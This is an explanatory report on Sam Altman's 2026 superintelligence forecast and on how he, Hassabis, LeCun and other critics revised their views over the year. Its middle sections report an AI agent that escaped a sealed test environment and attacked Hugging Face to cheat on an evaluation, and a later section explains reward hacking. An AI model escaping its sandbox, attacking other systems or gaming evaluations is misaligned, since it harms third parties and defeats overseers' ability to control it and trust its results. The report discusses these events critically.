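Even a score of 100% would not show that AI could run a major company, because the index compares agents with ordinary professionals, while Altman's standard for superintelligence was doing better "than any executive". A freelancer also starts with a brief and finishes when the client accepts the work, whereas a chief executive has to decide what the project should be, persuade people to do it and deal with the consequences. METR makes a similar point about its own tasks, warning that most jobs involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score,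 and that AI agents do worse when the work is messy.

A direct test would put an AI in charge of several real companies. It would have to run for years, because a manager can raise one year's profit by cutting research or neglecting maintenance. In early December 2026, about 14 months of Altman's "couple of years" remained, so a trial started then could not produce a convincing result in time.

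## What Altman and his critics said later in 2026

Altman talked about superintelligence for the rest of 2026, but he seems not to have repeated the date he gave in February in his widely reported interviews. His language became more dramatic and his timing vaguer, and by December he was asking for limits on the technology he had forecast. Hassabis, however, gave a more precise date than before.

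### Hassabis's new date

In May, at Google's annual developer conference, Hassabis said that people would come to see this period as "the foothills of singularity". The singularity usually means a point when AI advances too fast for people to follow or predict. He then told the news site Axios that he expected AGI by 2029 or 2030, according to NDTV.

The new date is one or two years earlier than the latest date in his Delhi keynote, and four or five years earlier than the end of the range he gave just before the keynote. But at Davos in January he had put the chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade at 50%, so he may not have changed his mind much. His reason was that AI agents were "really happening now" and would be much more useful in another year. In the remarks NDTV quoted, he did not say whether anyone had closed the gaps he listed in Delhi.

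Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told NDTV that he was "not too optimistic" about the shorter timeline. He argued that the current type of model cannot capture realistic human behaviour, and that developers are running short of original data as AI-generated text spreads. His objection about human behaviour still applies to a job like managing people, but the one about data looks weaker after the autumn's results in mathematics, where models can learn from checking their own attempts.

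NDTV also contrasted Hassabis's date with an even earlier one from Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company. But Musk made that prediction in April 2024, when he said AI would be smarter than the smartest human "within two years", so his deadline had passed before Hassabis spoke.

### Altman and the singularity

Months before the summit, in a June 2025 blog post titled *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. He predicted that 2026 would "likely" bring systems capable of novel insights, which was right about mathematics, and that 2027 might bring robots that can do real-world tasks.

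In July 2026, Altman went further, telling the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026). A few days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

This sounds like a much earlier date than February's, but that depends on what he meant by "singularity". The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term, expected human-level AI around 2029 and, around 2045, a merger of people and computers that would be an unmistakable break from the past. Altman's singularity is gradual, and daily life can look normal while it happens. Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that on this view each new ability can count as another sign that the change has come. In the Hungarian news report *Súlyos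 állításokat tett az OpenAI vezére a mesterséges intelligenciáról*, Domján (2026) took him to mean that AI could now speed up its own development, which is a narrower claim and easier to test.

Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Hugging Face attack did not show that the singularity had arrived. The agent had escaped, but it was still pursuing a task people had set, and OpenAI could shut it down. Jackson's standard for the singularity, an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, differs from the one in Altman's February forecast, because a system could do better research than any scientist without having goals of its own.

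In August, Altman was more cautious about the economy. That month, TIME published *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), based on long interviews with OpenAI's leaders about their plans. Altman also told the podcaster David Senra, in an interview of over an hour, that when GPT-4 came out in 2023 he had expected it to shake up the software industry quickly, and that he had underestimated the inertia of people and companies. He used himself as an example: he had Codex, but he still clicked through his email, copied and pasted, and kept to-do lists as he had for 20 years. This account comes from 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), a Chinese version of the interview whose title means "We overestimated how fast AI would change the world".

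This admission was about adoption and did not change the date Altman gave in February for superintelligence. He had made a similar point at Express Adda, but this time he conceded that one of his own past expectations had been wrong.

### "Pace the frontier"

In early September OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Altman had not expected this so soon, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). The same week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

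Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, largely accepted the criticism, replying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." On 12 September he published an essay calling on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Samrat X and Sharma report that Musk and Hassabis also backed the essay.

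Altman had already alluded to a pact with other AI companies in an hour-long interview with Fortune on Friday 11 September, the day before the essay (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). He said he would have no problem defying his investors if he needed to pause or stop development. He also said it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and when asked about timing he answered, "I would say not 2026," IBTimes India reported. Shontell wrote that the listing would not take place until 2027.

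Altman gave a technical reason for caution, saying he did not think OpenAI could "push much further on capabilities" without more progress on alignment and on monitorability, which is how well people can see what a model is doing and why. His February forecast assumed "our current trajectory", so if the leading companies slow down on purpose, superintelligence could arrive after 2028 even if he judged the technology correctly.

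In the same interview, Altman showed less interest in definitions. When Fortune's editor proposed that AGI means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, he agreed but complained of "too much focus on the pedantic", meaning arguments about whether AI had crossed a particular line. By then his co-founder Greg Brockman had greeted OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", which comes close to the claim that Kevin Roose had predicted a company would make in 2026 or 2027. Altman has a point that disputes over labels can distract from what the models can do. But his February forecast was that AI would cross such a line by a certain time, and judging it requires some agreement on where the line is.

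By 14 September, Altman was calling for a "narrow middle path" on which companies would avoid both reckless speed and a dangerous concentration of power, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* (2026). Of the two dangers, he had stressed concentration of power in Delhi. He returned to it in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), a conversation published in October, where he also said that keeping a superhuman model safely inside a test environment was an unsolved problem.

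### A limit relative to people

On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They gave human empowerment and control as their reason both for continuing to build AI and for limiting how far superintelligence may surpass people. They still treated superintelligence as a future development, something to "look ahead to", but the main statements that newspapers reported included no date for it.

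Under their proposal, AI companies would agree on a limit to how far AI can exceed people and would raise that limit as safety techniques improve and people do too. Before crossing each new threshold of ability, a company would also have to show that its safeguards were good enough, as Constantin explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

They argued that alignment alone would not be enough. Even with a perfectly aligned system, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control," they wrote, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. In Delhi in February, Altman had used "superintelligence" to mean outdoing the best people at their jobs. A board of directors can still understand a decision by a chief executive who is better than any other, and mathematicians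 can usually follow a great proof once they have it. The November essay was mainly about minds that people could not follow at all, so a system could meet the February definition and stay well under the November limit.

A limit requires a measurement. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which it called its closest approximation of a model's IQ, together with other tests, according to webindia123's *I love people more* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

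perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A lower score is better. Perplexity is precise and useful for comparing models on the same text, but no perplexity score corresponds to being twice as clever as a person or being able to run a company.

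Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objected to the idea of measuring how smart a system is. He quoted the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence "is what the tests test", and noted that two AI researchers had collected some 70 definitions of it. Whatever intelligence is, Brock wrote, "the assumption that it comes in quantities has never been earned." This objection is stronger against the data-centre claim, which adds up the world's intellectual capacity, than against the November proposal, because regulators can set a useful limit with an imperfect measure. They do this when they use blood alcohol to decide who is too drunk to drive.

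In a podcast episode released by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz on 6 December, Altman agreed with "the SF crowd", meaning people in San Francisco's AI industry, that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026). He had placed humanity past the event horizon in 2025 and inside the singularity in July 2026, so these phrases should not be read as measurements.

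Altman came closest to giving a date when he said that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029, as Sanders reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026). The deadline for the data-centre claim is the end of 2028. He expected the next generation of models to invent things that had been impossible before, possibly nanobots or a space elevator, but he had no strong sense of how much slower progress would be in sciences that depend on physical experiments.

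In 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), an edited Chinese transcript of the podcast, Altman also said it would be hard to find an expert in AI or mathematics who had expected, at the start of the year, what models could do by the end of it. A forecaster surprised by such progress would normally bring the date forward. Altman instead dropped the date and asked for a limit, perhaps because he thought superintelligence was close enough for the exact year to matter less, or because he now expected companies to slow down.

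He said that as a "natural-born tech accelerationist" he supported a limit with regret, but his confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high". He did not want the limit to last forever, because he thought people would get smarter too, through better explanations from machines, discoveries in biology or devices connected to the brain.

### The sceptics after the mathematics

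No prominent sceptic from February seems to have announced a change of mind after the mathematical results. LeCun's later views are the best documented. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling LLMs a dead end in July, before those results. The Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him as saying in Seoul on 12 October, after the Navier–Stokes announcement, that AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development.

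The exception for mathematics is a small concession. Altman had already made it in Delhi, with a "perhaps" that he now dropped. He still expected AI to improve gradually in many fields, without a system suddenly arriving that could dominate people, and he opposed the calls to slow down.

He also offered new evidence for his own approach in a study with Randall Balestriero, posted on 29 October. They reported that a small model with well-chosen data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size, according to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*. This supports his view that size is not everything, but it is weak evidence about 2028, because a company with enough money can use the larger model anyway or copy the smaller one.

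Alexandr Wang of Meta, a former colleague of LeCun, took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. He warned against handing society over to it. According to Imperatrice in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (2026), LeCun replied that an AI that still cannot drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny sort of superintelligence.

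Both men were partly arguing about what "superintelligence" means. In Delhi, Wang had used the word for a kind of personal assistant, but by November he was using it for a system that helps settle famous problems. LeCun had already used driving as a test in February. Driving was never part of Altman's definition, but the joke is a fair reminder that these systems' abilities are uneven.

The programmer Jay Kruer gave more detailed reasons for staying sceptical. In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, Kruer (2026) called pure mathematics "the absolute best case scenario" for AI agents working to an exact specification. A theorem's statement already defines success precisely, mathematicians have checked that statement for decades, and the proof checker Lean is designed to resist cheating. In most other work, somebody first has to write down what counts as success, or the model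 may find a way to score well without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking.

Writing those specifications is expensive. Kruer estimated that a typical project to design a computer processor has about three times as many people specifying and checking the design as creating it. Few experts in any field are good at writing exact specifications, and experts often discover what they want only while doing the work. If so, automating a task could cost more than paying somebody to do it.

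This is a good argument against the business half of Altman's definition, because no one can write an exact specification for running a company well. But it goes too far if it implies that AI can do little without one. By November, AI agents were completing many real freelance projects, even though freelance clients don't write their briefs in a formal language such as Lean.

### From "it isn't near" to "why build it?"

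In February, critics mainly asked whether superintelligence was close. From September, some of the most prominent critics accepted that it might be close and asked why the companies were still building it. Coxon thought "superhuman systems" were coming soon. He put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that this was "not an unreasonable estimate", although nobody knew how to make a sensible one.

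Altman's usual answer is that the benefits are enormous and that competition keeps any one company from holding all the power. He and Brockman also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. A company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. That is a real difficulty, but it is a weaker excuse than it was, because OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September despite the competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, webindia123 reported. The companies can evidently slow down for a while, but it is unknown how long they would hold back if a rival did not.

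The older criticism also continued. Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer at Berkeley and the French institute Inria, told the newspaper Libération in October that superintelligence was "a science-fiction term". He called the companies' support for slowing down "theater". He thought they intended to continue anyway and wanted to look responsible while controlling how governments regulated them.

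Jordan also connected the warnings with plans to sell shares. A listed company has to explain any missed targets to shareholders every three months, and he thought "saving humanity" would give it a "ready-made excuse for avoiding accountability" (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). Coxon's resignation did not impress him either, because researchers who leave such companies may already own valuable stock options.

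LeCun shares Jordan's low opinion of the warnings but disagreed with him about the marketing. Telling the public that AI could kill everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", he told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He thought Amodei was "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes the warnings. LeCun blamed the Hugging Face attack on leaky and badly designed test environments, and said the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do".

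A warning can benefit a company even if it frightens customers, for example by making regulators think that only a few large firms should be allowed to build advanced AI. Samrat X and Sharma argued that this benefit would not make the danger any less real.

LeCun's account of the Hugging Face attack is not very reassuring either. If an agent broke into another company's systems because it was doing what people had asked, better engineering might prevent the next attack. But someone has to do that engineering every time, and the agents are getting more capable.

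### How much the revisions count

When several well-informed people change their minds in the same direction, an outsider has some reason to follow, and more reason if they did so independently. Suppose someone gives early superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by 2028, or odds of 1 to 4, and each expert's revision would double those odds on its own. Three independent revisions would multiply the odds by eight and raise the estimate to 67%. If the second and third experts were only following the first, the odds should double just once, which would raise the estimate to 33%.

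September's agreement looks more like the second case. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed one essay by Amodei, and Altman had been discussing a pact with his competitors before the essay appeared. They agreed that AI should advance more slowly, and none of them gave a new date for superintelligence when they did. Their companies also share interests, since a slowdown that binds everyone would hurt each of them less than stopping alone.

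Hassabis's revision in May is better evidence about timing because he gave a date and spoke before the autumn's results. But the change was fairly small, and he announced it around a Google product event. Wang's revision in November followed a proof that everyone could read about, so most of its value as evidence comes from the proof. An executive's opinion adds something only if it draws on information outsiders lack, such as knowledge of unreleased models, and Altman said in December that OpenAI's intuitions about what its newest models could do were often wrong.

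The critics who did not change their views are also hard to learn from. LeCun's view already allowed for success in mathematics, so he had nothing to revise. Kruer suggested a more practical check. Software companies still employ programmers who would score far below the models on the usual tests, and he took this as a sign that the models cannot yet work without close supervision. If those companies stop hiring them but produce as much software as before, he will have a reason to change his mind.
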